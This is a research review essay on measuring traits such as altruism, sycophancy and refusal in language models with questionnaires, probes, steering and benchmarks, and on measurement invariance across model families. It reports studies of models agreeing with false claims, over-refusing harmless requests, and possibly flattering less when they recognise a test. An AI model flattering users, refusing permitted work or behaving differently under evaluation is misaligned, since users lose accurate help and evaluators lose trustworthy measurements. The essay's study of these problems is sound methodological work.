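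Prompts that encouraged altruism raised the ratings and the probe readings together. Prompts that encouraged self-interest gave results similar to those with no prompt, perhaps because the model was already selfish or because selfishness lies along a different direction.

Steering also changed the model's choices. In the Dictator Game, where the model decides how much of $100 to give away, steering raised the average gift from $15 to $55. This is a better result than in the risk-taking study by Kocielnik and colleagues, where steering changed the questionnaire answers but not the gambling choices. But the measures did not change by the same amount. In a game about compensating another player for a loss, strong steering tripled the altruism ratings but raised the payment by only half.

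Steering toward forgiveness raised the judge's forgiveness ratings in every game, but in several games it made the model's choices less forgiving. In games where another player had betrayed the model's trust, the steered model's responses described carefully rebuilding confidence, and it sent only about $30. Without steering, its responses tended to express sympathy for the other player and focus on the possible gains from investing. Based on the judge's ratings alone, the forgiveness direction would have appeared to work.

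The ratings and the choices are both behavioral measures, so treating behavior as a single method in the matrix would hide the disagreement between them. The ratings and the probe also share a flaw because both depend on GPT-4.1-mini, which selected the replies the researchers used to build the directions and later rated the games.

Sun and Zhang also tested whether the model distinguishes its own altruism from the altruism it expects of others. When it had to predict another player's gift, steering along a direction for expected altruism changed the prediction more than steering along the original direction did. This suggests two partly separate representations, but the direction for expected altruism might just be stronger. Ruling that out would require knowing how much each direction changes the model's own gifts as well.

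### Sixteen traits and 272 students

Measuring more traits allows a stricter test of whether each direction is specific to one trait. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, November 2026) used 272 Taiwanese university students' answers to seven questionnaires covering 16 traits, including empathy, loneliness, life satisfaction and the Big Five. The prompt contained one student's answers to one questionnaire, and the model had to answer the others as that student would. The study tested 14 model variants, the base and instruct versions of seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models.

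The researchers computed a direction for each trait by setting a persona's answers on that trait to their highest or lowest values and randomizing the rest. They then checked whether traits that go together in students have similar directions in the model. The 16 traits form 120 pairs, each with a cosine between directions and a correlation between students' scores. The cosines and the student correlations correlated 0.66 in Qwen 14B Instruct, 0.42 in Qwen 7B Instruct and 0.37 in Llama 8B Instruct, but no more than 0.14 in any base model. Similar wording in the questionnaires explained almost none of the match. The choice of layer mattered more, and choosing it by a fixed rule lowered the Qwen 14B Instruct figure from 0.66 to 0.51.

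This is close to Campbell and Fiske's fourth criterion, but it compares a model's activations with people's answers. A match therefore shows that the model has learned which traits go together in people. For example, a model can represent lonely people as less satisfied with life without being lonely itself.

The larger models also exaggerated the pattern in their answers. In Qwen 14B Instruct, the differences between strong and weak correlations were about 1.5 times as large as in the students. Models whose directions matched the students' correlations better tended to exaggerate more (r = 0.68 across the 14 variants), but the correlation was 0.90 among instruct models and only 0.17 among base models. Qwen 14B Base exaggerated the differences by 28% even though its directions hardly matched the students' correlations, so a model can produce the pattern in its answers without showing it in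 these directions.

Hsu and colleagues also trained probes to predict the students' other scores from activations. They used ridge regression, which limits the size of a probe's weights. The predicted scores exaggerated the correlations between traits in all nine models. But the same procedure also exaggerated correlations in artificial data where the true ones were known, by up to about 50% when the data were noisy. Predictions for different traits can use the same information, which makes the traits look more alike than they are. In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, this would appear as method variance shared by the probes.

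The steering results were mixed. In Llama 8B Instruct, the researchers steered along 16 directions fitted to predict the students' scores and measured the effect on all 16 traits. After they removed general differences between rows and columns, the steering-response matrix correlated 0.28 with the students' correlations (p = 0.009). A smaller matrix, built from nine directions of the kind that had matched the students' correlations earlier, correlated only 0.14 with them (p = 0.22). Results in other models depended on the layer and on how the researchers computed the directions.

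Even the 0.28 may result partly from the fitting method, because directions fitted to correlated scores tend to resemble each other. The figure also measures whether steering one trait affects related traits more than unrelated ones, not whether each direction affects its own trait most.

Hsu, Chou and Chen can change a model's answers by steering, but they do not claim that the model uses these directions when it answers as a student. One could test this by removing a direction during the student task and checking whether answers about that trait change more than answers about other traits.

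## Whether sycophancy and refusal are single constructs

Researchers who give sycophancy one row in the matrix assume it is a single trait. If flattering users and agreeing with their mistakes are separate traits, a good questionnaire about flattery and a good test of false agreement may correlate weakly, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that one of the measures is bad. The same problem applies to refusal, which ranges from declining to help with a crime to saying a question is too vague to answer.

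Researchers can look for three signs that several behaviors are forms of one construct:

- Scores on the different forms rise and fall together across cases.
- The forms share a direction in the model's activations.
- An intervention on one form, such as steering, carries over to the others.

These tests can give conflicting results. As with the general alignment factor, scores may move together across models only because developers work on several behaviors at once. Comparing directions can also give a different result from intervening on them. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two activations exceeds 3. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so they look unrelated, but steering by the same amount along either one raises the sum equally and therefore has the same effect on refusal.

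### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer and colleagues) compared the directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. It used arithmetic and simple facts that the models demonstrably knew, so ignorance could not explain a wrong answer. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine 0.99) and nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07), then became somewhat more similar in later layers. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer.

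Steering could also change one behavior with little effect on the others. Averaged over layers, steering Qwen3-30B toward sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points and that of the next most affected behavior by 1.0. The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering toward praise changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and that of another behavior by 7.9.

The evidence that praise is separate is stronger than the evidence for two kinds of agreement. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Agreement with true claims therefore had no room to rise, so a direction that increased every kind of agreement would have produced the same steering result. A harder set of questions about common misconceptions is more informative, because the model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers before steering.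 On those questions, steering along the direction for genuine agreement changed the target behavior about 2.9 times as much as any other behavior.

The researchers inserted praise into the example replies regardless of whether the user was right. Their result therefore shows that a model can separate praise from agreement, but not how often the two occur together in ordinary replies. In their later study of excessive praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that an existing measure of social sycophancy, which covers emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing, had a rank correlation of 0.44 with human judgments of excessive praise. These forms of sycophancy are related, but measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

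A direction computed from a mix of different forms of sycophancy overlaps with the direction for each form, so it can move several separate behaviors at once. Earlier researchers' success in steering "sycophancy" with a single direction therefore doesn't show that it is a single construct.

### Facts, opinions and motives

Two forms of sycophancy can share a direction in one model but not in another. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied how models respond when a user pushes back. In factual sycophancy, the model first corrects a false claim and then accepts it. In opinion sycophancy, it first stays neutral and then endorses the user's opinion. The researchers trained a probe on each form and tested it on both. A probe scores 1 if it always ranks a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one, and 0.5 if it does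 no better than chance.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Steering also suggested that factual and opinion sycophancy are closely related in Gemma but more separate in Llama. The steering directions for the two forms had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Gemma, each direction worked about as well on the other form as on its own. In Llama, steering along the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while steering along the factual direction changed it by only 19. The lowest rate of opinion sycophancy reached in Llama was 7% with two separate directions, compared with 14% with a combined one.

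Even Gemma's result may not extend to sycophancy in general. Every conversation used one of the same ten pushback phrases, and the sycophantic replies always abandoned an earlier position, so the shared direction could represent giving in, which may differ from deferring to an opinion the user states at the start. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which follows sycophancy through 741 checkpoints, cites a companion study that separated the two. In that study, models rarely gave up a correct answer under a bare challenge before post-training, but did so afterward.

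A probe's ability to tell two forms of a behavior apart is weak evidence that they are separate constructs. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) prompted a Gemma 2 model to agree with users out of warmth, a desire for approval or fear of conflict. A classifier given only the replies identified the condition 57.8% of the time, while probes identified it perfectly from layer 14 onward. But each motive had its own system prompt, so the probes may have detected the prompt rather than the motive. The probes still reached 96.7% accuracy when situations that created different kinds of pressure replaced the prompts, though the wording of the situations differed too. The three motives also shared a dominant direction and differed only in smaller components, so the same activations could support a claim of one construct or of three.

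### Sycophancy and willingness to change an answer

A model can score low on sycophancy because it resists changing its answer, whoever makes the claim. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) added claims to multiple-choice questions and varied who made them. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the claim came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Half of the claims were correct, so Opus 5 was also rejecting useful corrections.

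Attempts to reduce sycophancy made models defer less to trustworthy sources as well as to users. Across models and methods, the two drops correlated at 0.87 in proprietary models and 0.90 in open ones. In two open models, Shapira and colleagues also disabled 1,000 weights that they had selected using sycophantic replies. This reduced sycophancy on new questions and wordings, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities hardly changed, so broad damage is an unlikely explanation.

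The intervention did not consistently carry over to excessive praise of a user's work or excessive validation of their views. Under the third test, deferring to a user's factual claims therefore has more in common with accepting a textbook's correction than with flattery, though it overlaps only partly with accepting such corrections. When the researchers selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of those weights matched the sycophancy set, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the sycophancy selection on new samples.

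This is compatible with the separation between sycophantic and genuine agreement. In that experiment, genuine agreement meant confirming a correct answer the model could already give, so the model didn't need to change its answer.

### The Social Sycophancy Scale

Many conversations have no correct answer that could be used to check for sycophancy. For these, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) introduces a questionnaire that people use to rate a chatbot's behavior. Its eight items cover three dimensions: uncritical agreement ("Supported A's viewpoint"), obsequiousness ("Showed excessive flattery") and excitement ("Appeared excited to engage with A").

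The final scale comes from two samples of 291 and 295 people, each of whom rated one conversation about a moral or personal problem. In the second sample, a model with three related factors fit significantly better than a model with one. But a general factor accounted for about 70% of the variance in total scores in the first sample and 61% in the second. The scale therefore supports both a total score and a separate score for each factor.

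The choice of conversations probably strengthened the general factor. Half came from a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be agreeable and flattering, and half from one instructed to challenge the user. These instructions raise or lower agreement and flattery together, much as a persona prompt can shift scores on two questionnaires together. A rough correction using the published means and standard deviations, which assumes the groups were equal in size, reduces the correlation between uncritical agreement and obsequiousness from 0.61 to about 0.22 within each type of chatbot in the first sample, and from 0.49 to about 0.27 in the second.

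A total score can also obscure components that correlate with another variable in opposite directions. In the two samples, obsequiousness correlated −0.26 and −0.34 with trust, while excitement correlated 0.24 and 0.25. The total correlated only −0.08 and −0.11, which on its own would suggest that sycophancy has little to do with trust.

Rehani and colleagues then had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations. The table shows how many points higher the sycophantic chatbot scored on the five-point scale:

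| | People, first sample | People, second sample | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 1.76 | 1.19 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.65 | 1.27 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 1.97 |
| Excitement | 0.42 | 0.40 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 1.85 |

The excitement ratings cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that language models can do what human raters do. People's ratings showed only a small difference in excitement, while the models' ratings showed one about as large as the difference in obsequiousness. People rated far fewer conversations, which might partly explain the mismatch, but a halo effect in the models' ratings would also produce it. A study that relies on language models as judges could therefore make sycophancy look more like a single construct than people find it to be.

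### Many directions for refusal, one effect

Refusal is an example of how the tests can disagree in a real model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three instruct models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included requests for help with crimes, questions with missing information, requests that assume the model has a body, and harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. Each category had a distinct direction, but the directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or abilities.

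Yet steering toward refusal along any of these directions had much the same effect. The models refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, in most cases until they refused nearly everything. The refusals differed mainly in style, with some directions making a model mention harm or illegality and others making it point out that it isn't human or say that it didn't understand. This may be because, in an analysis of the models' internal features, a core of features was active across the categories, while others were specific to particular styles or subjects.

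Two choices in the study may exaggerate how similar the effects were. First, the main comparison used strong steering, and directions that make a model refuse almost everything will look alike. The two refusal rates also rose together under weaker steering, however, with a somewhat more gradual rise for some categories unrelated to safety. Second, the scoring recorded only whether the model refused, so differences in style could not affect the result. In this experiment, refusal behaved like one construct for predicting whether a model will comply, but not for explaining why it refuses.

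### Fifty-six benchmarks

Desai and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on whether scores rise and fall together across models. They tested 53 instruct models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They excluded four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median model, and four on which models' rankings depended on whether they followed the answer format. One of the second four required single-word replies, although 52 of its 1,000 correct answers had two words.

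The researchers grouped the remaining 48 benchmarks by the concept each benchmark's creators said it measured, then correlated how the benchmarks ranked the models. Capability benchmarks for the same concept consistently agreed, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were near or below zero. Answers to individual items showed a similar difference. When two benchmarks shared a concept, giving each model a separate trait level on each benchmark, rather than one for both, improved predictions by an average of 0.032 for safety concepts and 0.012 for capability concepts.

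Capability benchmarks agreed with one another but did not distinguish reasoning from knowledge. Correlations between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were about as strong as correlations within each group. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks for the same concept.

Models that did better on refusal had a strong tendency to do worse on over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). In the item analysis, using separate trait levels gave a larger improvement for this pair (0.062) than for any other. The two could still be opposite ends of a single strictness dimension. The analysis assumed that a higher trait level raises scores on both benchmarks, so opposite ends of one dimension would also appear to need separate levels. The researchers describe reversing the scores for privacy and unsafe behavior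 to avoid this problem, but not those for over-refusal.

The scoring format also mattered. In a partial Mantel test on reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format predicted similarity better (coefficient 0.275) than sharing a concept did (0.138). The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by a language model. When the researchers combined the first two formats into one category, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

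The second result is hard to interpret because all but one of the refusal benchmarks used a language-model judge, while none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did. A real difference between refusal and capability could therefore look like an effect of the judge. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, does support the researchers' explanation, because its model rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of other refusal benchmarks.

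Bias benchmarks provide a cleaner comparison. Scores for gender and race bias from the same benchmark agreed more than scores for gender bias from different benchmarks, the pattern Campbell and Fiske warned about.

BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, behaves like a reasoning test. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy's correlations with reasoning benchmarks were on average 0.15 stronger than its correlations with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Commercial developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result. The same check supported treating OR-Bench as a measure of over-refusal, because it correlated far more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks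 than with any of the capability concepts tested.

Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between benchmarks does not prove that the benchmarks are bad, because a safety concept may cover several distinct things. They compare this to the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's health that need not correlate. Their own benchmark groups are also broad. The "unsafe behavior" group includes a test of sycophancy and a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and there is little reason to expect the two to agree.

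These results contrast with the general alignment factor that Petrova and Burden found. The effect of format is another reason to doubt their use of a single judge.

### What one score can support

A sycophancy score can be used to compare models only on the form of sycophancy that the test covers. If the test measures how often models accept false claims after pushback, a lower score doesn't show that a model flatters less. Suppose one model praises excessively in 30% of replies and accepts false claims in 10%, while another does the reverse. Both average 20%, but they need different training. A multitrait-multimethod matrix should therefore have separate rows for excessive praise and accepting false claims until the data show that they belong together. A developer who claims to have reduced sycophancy should also test forms that the training did not target, and check that the model still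 accepts good corrections.

A refusal score can show how strict a model is on a particular set of requests. It needs an over-refusal score beside it, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests. Even together, the two scores don't distinguish refusing for safety reasons from refusing because the model misunderstood the question, so a researcher who cares about the reason has to score it separately.

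A total score across several forms of sycophancy can still be useful if the researcher states what it includes and how it weights each part. Someone who considers flattery and false agreement equally harmful could add their scores even if the two were unrelated. The total would measure how much unwanted behavior a model shows, but a change in it would not show which behavior had changed.

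## Whether a measure means the same thing in different models

Comparing models on a sycophancy score assumes the score means the same thing in each model. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. When it fails, one model can score higher than another without having more of the trait, and correlations across models can appear or disappear for reasons unrelated to the trait.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a definition that the psychometrician Meredith published in 1993. A test is invariant if, among cases with the same trait level, scores have the same distribution in every group:

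P(score | trait, group) = P(score | trait)

This is hard to check directly, so researchers compare the parts of an equation for each item:

answer = intercept + loading · trait + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one point, and the intercept is the expected answer at a trait level of zero. Researchers usually test for invariance in steps, each of which adds a requirement:

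| Step | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | The general structure of the answers, but no scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences within groups, and how the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Group averages |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Group averages, and how often scores are extreme |

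Suppose two model families both have a sycophancy level of 3.0 on a five-point scale, and the measure has a loading of 1 in both. Family A's intercept is 0, so it scores 3.0. Family B's intercept is 0.5, perhaps because its models tend to give higher ratings, so it scores 3.5. The measure still ranks models correctly within each family, but it wrongly makes family B look more sycophantic than family A.

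The shift also changes the correlations in the matrix. Suppose half the models come from each family, and scores within a family have a standard deviation of 0.25. If a caution questionnaire has the same shift, it will correlate 0.50 with the sycophancy questionnaire across all the models, even if the two are uncorrelated within each family. If only the sycophancy questionnaire has the shift, its correlation with an unbiased probe will drop from, say, 0.60 within families to 0.42 overall.

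Unequal loadings are harder to notice. If family B instead has an intercept of 1.5 and a loading of 0.5, a model with a trait level of 3.0 scores 3.0, as it would in family A. But models with levels of 2.0 and 4.0 score 2.5 and 3.5, so the family looks half as varied as it is.

Two models with the same score can have different expected trait levels even when loadings and intercepts are equal across groups, such as model families. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that equal expected levels also require the groups to have equal trait averages and equally reliable scores. Because scores contain random error, the best estimate of a model's trait level lies between its score and its family's average. Suppose reliability is 0.80 in two families, and the average trait level is one point higher in family B than in family A. If a model from each family gets the same score, the best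 estimate is (1 − 0.80) × 1 = 0.2 points higher for the model from family B. The gap is small when reliability is high and similar in both families.

### Human tests given to language models

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating language models with human tests and build new tests instead. They compare giving a personality test to a model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which might return a number although the robot has no pulse. Similar average scores in people and models are poor evidence that a test measures the same thing in both. In one human sample, averages on the Big Five ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a 1–5 scale, and a model that gives the same answer to every item of a balanced questionnaire also scores near the middle.

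Sühr and colleagues demonstrate this with one item about being inventive, from a standard Big Five questionnaire. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in answers. When they gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance. GPT-4's answers to the item were also almost as strongly related to neuroticism (0.24).

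The item is therefore a poor measure of differences between runs of GPT-4, but it doesn't necessarily work differently in GPT-4 than in people. The loadings are standardized, so they depend on how much the trait varies. If the runs varied about a third as much in open-mindedness as people do, and the item otherwise worked identically, its loading would also fall from 0.60 to 0.25. The runs plausibly did vary little, since 18 of the 60 items got the same answer in every run. Sühr and colleagues reply that their earlier work also found no invariance when they created variation with personas or random first answers.

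Similar correlations between total scores don't establish invariance either. *Assessment and Manipulation of Latent Constructs in Pre-trained Language Models* (Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues, 2024) found that anxiety and depression scores correlated positively across 88 models, as they do in people. None of its five kinds of validation check compared item loadings or intercepts in models with those in people.

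*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that invariance is a poor standard for judging simulated personalities because human tests often lack it between human groups. *GYROval*, a test of cultural values in language models, builds on a human values index that lacks invariance across countries and cultural zones.

Researchers who compare cultures disagree about how much such failures matter. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that many of them are arithmetic artifacts of answer scales with fixed ends. If nearly everyone in one country answers 5 on a 1–5 scale, the answers vary little, so the items correlate weakly even if people understand them. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, respond that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. Part of the dispute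 is whether a values index has to reflect one underlying trait. If it is defined as the sum of its parts, like the Apgar score, the parts need not correlate in the same way everywhere.

The arithmetic argument seems relevant to comparisons between models, some of which give the lowest possible answer to almost every item about distress. It shows that a failed invariance test doesn't prove that the items mean something different, but it gives no reason to assume that the scores are comparable. It also does little to justify comparisons between people and models. Meyer and colleagues found that the averages of forward and reverse items correlate negatively across people and positively across models. This is a failure of the basic structure, whereas much of the dispute about comparing cultures concerns the stricter steps of invariance testing.

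### Training can change what a questionnaire measures

A test built for language models can still fail to be invariant across models. The best evidence comes from *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (July 2026). Plisiecki and colleagues found that the main component of 50 models' questionnaire scores split into two dimensions, then based distress and warmth scales on the models' own patterns of answers. The distress scale also includes other claims that assistants learn to avoid, such as "Gaining power is one of my ambitions".

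According to the theory, the two dimensions come from different effects of training, which gives the assistant a warm self-description and suppresses claims about distress that the model would still make on behalf of a typical person. Plisiecki and colleagues gave the final version of the questionnaire, with 24 items per dimension, to 206 open-weight models from 11 organizations: 82 base models, 101 released assistants and 23 checkpoints from intermediate stages of training. They could score 183 of the 206 models, including 67 pairs of a base model and its trained version.

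| | Base models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Models scored | 82 | 101 |
| Average loading, distress | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Average loading, warmth | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Correlation between distress and warmth | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Same, after adjusting for response bias | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In base models, the distress and warmth items both loaded strongly on one general factor (0.81 and 0.84), so a base model that claimed more warmth also tended to claim more distress. Across all the trained models, the two dimensions were nearly unrelated once response bias was removed. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that training separates the two dimensions, and that models trained toward a different ideal might have different dimensions. This fits Hsu, Chou and Chen's finding that trait directions matched the pattern of correlations in people only in instruct models.

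The separation is less clear within subgroups of the trained models. Among the 69 that ran under their own chat format, distress and warmth correlated only 0.13. Among the 32 that the researchers reached through a hosted service, mostly very large models, the correlation was 0.63, higher than in base models. Plisiecki and colleagues attribute this to the mix of models in the group. They may be right, but even so, training does not produce two unrelated scores in every set of models.

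The researchers restricted base models to the numbers on the scale because only about 5% of a base model's answers were usable in a pilot test with a chat format. The trained models could write anything, including a refusal, so differences between the two groups reflect both training and format. Scores were also less reliable in base models (0.62 for distress and 0.69 for warmth), which makes it harder to detect two dimensions in those models.

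A formal test rejected equal loadings across the two groups (p ≈ 0.0002), mainly because of the distress items. The warmth loadings were almost the same. Training raised warmth by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 62 of the 67 pairs, and Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the measurements behind this result are comparable. But comparing averages also requires equal intercepts, and they report no test of those. The change of format could have shifted the intercepts.

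The distress scale gives some evidence that the increase in warmth wasn't just a shift in response bias. Both scales have 20 forward items and four reverse items, so a general increase in agreement would have raised both scores by about the same amount. Distress scores rose by only 0.04 on average. Response bias could explain the whole increase in warmth only if training also reduced distress itself by about 0.16.

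Distress scores changed greatly in both directions, which the average doesn't show. In one Qwen model, the score fell from 0.47 to 0.08 after training. Larger models tended to score lower on distress if they were trained (r = −0.42) but not if they were base models (r = 0.11). Interpreting the correlation among trained models doesn't require invariance between base and trained models, but it does require the questionnaire to work the same way in small and large models. This also needs testing, because the reliability of the distress scale was 0.74 in the models with their own chat format and 0.95 in the hosted models, which were mostly larger.

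### Probes and steering in different models

A questionnaire at least gives every model the same items, but a sycophancy probe is a different list of numbers in each model, often of a different length, and the activations of two models have no natural correspondence. Researchers can use fitted maps to transfer a probe's direction from one model to another, but this loses some accuracy, and the transferred direction may still differ from the one the second model uses.

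A common scale therefore has to come from texts given to every model. Suppose unflattering reference texts average a raw reading of 12 in one model and 300 in another, while flattering ones average 20 in the first and 500 in the second. If each model's unflattering average is set to 0 and its flattering average to 1, a reading of 16 in the first model and a reading of 400 in the second both become 0.5.

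This makes the probes agree at the two ends only. To check the range between them, the researcher can collect new texts that people have rated for flattery and fit a line in each model:

probe score = intercept + slope · rated flattery

The slope and intercept correspond to the loading and intercept of a questionnaire item. If texts with a rating of 0.5 average 0.5 on one probe and 0.8 on the other, models that flatter mildly will look more sycophantic on the second probe. The probes should also have similar sensitivity to nuisances such as length. Otherwise, one may measure flattery while the other partly measures reply length. Rescaling can't fix this difference in structure.

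All the models should read the same texts during calibration. If each model reads its own replies, a higher average for one model could mean either that the probe works differently on that model or that the model flatters more.

A steering dose α also doesn't mean the same thing in different models. Adding a vector of length 4 changes a typical activation of length 10 by 40%, but one of length 40,000 by 0.01%. Researchers could match doses by their share of the typical activation length, by their side effects on neutral text, or by how far they move a calibrated probe. These methods measure different things and can rank models differently. For example, matching side effects shows how much sycophancy changes for a given disturbance to the model, while matching probe movement shows how much it changes for a given internal change. Researchers should choose a method before seeing the results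 and report whether another method changes the ranking.

The outcome also needs a common unit. If steering raises flattery from 45 to 55% of replies in one model and from 90 to 95% in another, the first effect is larger in percentage points but smaller on the log-odds scale of an item response model (0.40 compared with 0.75). The log-odds scale gives more weight to a rise near 100%, where there is little room left to increase. Reporting both scales shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of scale.

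### Checks for a few dozen models

A full test of invariance fits a factor model in each group, which usually requires hundreds of cases. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tried a check based on confirmatory factor analysis with 100 simulated people per language model, but left it out of their scores because the factor models did not converge reliably. With a few dozen language models, simpler checks can find large problems, though passing them doesn't establish invariance.

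Differential item functioning means that an item gets different answers from groups with the same trait level. To look for it, a researcher can predict each item from the average of the other items, the model's family and the combination of the two:

answer = β₀ + β₁ · other items + β₂ · family + β₃ · other items × family

A β₂ clearly different from zero suggests a shifted intercept, and a β₃ clearly different from zero suggests a different loading. With ten models in each of two families and a residual standard deviation of 1 point after accounting for the other items, a difference must be at least about 0.9 points to be significant, so the test would usually miss a 0.5-point shift in a single item.

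It would also miss a shift that affects every item equally, as in the example with scores of 3.0 and 3.5. Every item would rise by 0.5, so none would stand out. Detecting such a shift requires something outside the questionnaire, such as reverse items or a behavioral measure that the researcher has good reason to trust in both families.

Matching models on the trait can be difficult. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares versions of a test in different languages without this matching, because language affects overall performance. It instead checks whether the items keep the same order, for example from easiest to hardest. Shao and colleagues compare the same model's answers to each item in Chinese and English, but they don't interpret the differences as differential item functioning because they haven't adjusted for the trait.

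Comparisons between model families need to allow for chance differences. *Lost in Translation* (2026) measures how much bias scores differ when the researcher repeats the procedure in the same language. Similarly, a researcher can split one model family at random and measure how much the halves differ.

Factor congruence compares the loadings as a set. If x and y are the loadings of the same items in two groups, Tucker's coefficient is

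φ = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient compares a factor's loadings in two model families, and is 1 if the loadings have the same proportions. Suppose three items have loadings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in one family and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4 in another. The coefficient is 0.99, which suggests excellent agreement. But swapping the first and third loadings in the second family still gives 0.95. The coefficient can be high simply because all the loadings are positive and similar in size, even if the items that load most strongly differ between families.

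To test whether loadings agree more than they would by chance, researchers can shuffle the items many times and check how often the shuffled loadings agree as well as the real ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did this 500 times for each of 37 language models that answered as Lithuanian employees. On a work engagement questionnaire, congruence with real employees averaged 0.86, but shuffled items averaged 0.76, and ten models did no better than chance. On a work performance questionnaire, congruence averaged slightly lower, at 0.83, but this was stronger evidence of agreement because shuffled items averaged only 0.37 and all 30 models with a usable solution did better than chance.

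Low congruence can also be misleading. When Plisiecki and colleagues repeatedly split their original 50 models into random halves, congruence between the halves averaged 0.77 for the first component and 0.48 for the second. Two families of 25 models could therefore differ this much even if the questionnaire worked identically in both. A study should compare its result with those from random splits of the models as well as those from shuffled items.

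If only a few items behave differently across model families (partial invariance), the researcher can still compare the families on the others. Suppose family A averages 3.0 on every item of a five-item questionnaire, while family B averages 3.0 on three items and 4.25 on the other two. Family B's overall average is 3.5, but removing the two unusual items from both scores makes the families equal. This assumes that the three remaining items are the sound ones, which the data alone can't prove. Removing items can also narrow the construct, so the researcher should report results with and without them.

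Finally, the researcher can repeat the factor analysis, leaving out one model family each time. Plisiecki and colleagues did this by developer with the answers behind their two original dimensions. Congruence with the full result never fell below 0.93, so no single developer was responsible for the structure. However, refitting can't reveal a bias that all developers' models share.

### Ranking models when invariance is untested

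If one model flatters users in 10% of the conversations in a behavioral test and another does so in 30%, a researcher can correctly rank the second as flattering more on that test. To conclude that it is more sycophantic in general, the researcher has to assume that the test works the same way in both models. That assumption could be wrong if one model recognizes the conversations as a test and flatters less in them than it does with real users.

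Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models usefully, but they cite evidence that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. A total score can also suit some purposes better than others. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analyzed 1,000 models' answers to MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Ability on science and technology questions correlated 0.965 with ability on the rest, yet choosing the top 50 models by total score left out 22% of the models that would be chosen for science and technology.

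A stable ranking is not evidence that a measure means the same thing in different models. *GYROval* ranked 20 models on cultural values, and their order largely held across topics and roles, even where scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. For a subset of models, it also largely held across two languages and two temperatures. But the answers always appeared in the same order, and of the 141 items whose options the researchers could classify, 129 listed the score-raising answer second. A model that favored the second option would score too high in every condition and keep its rank. A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but the researchers did not keep the details needed to judge how small an effect it could have detected.

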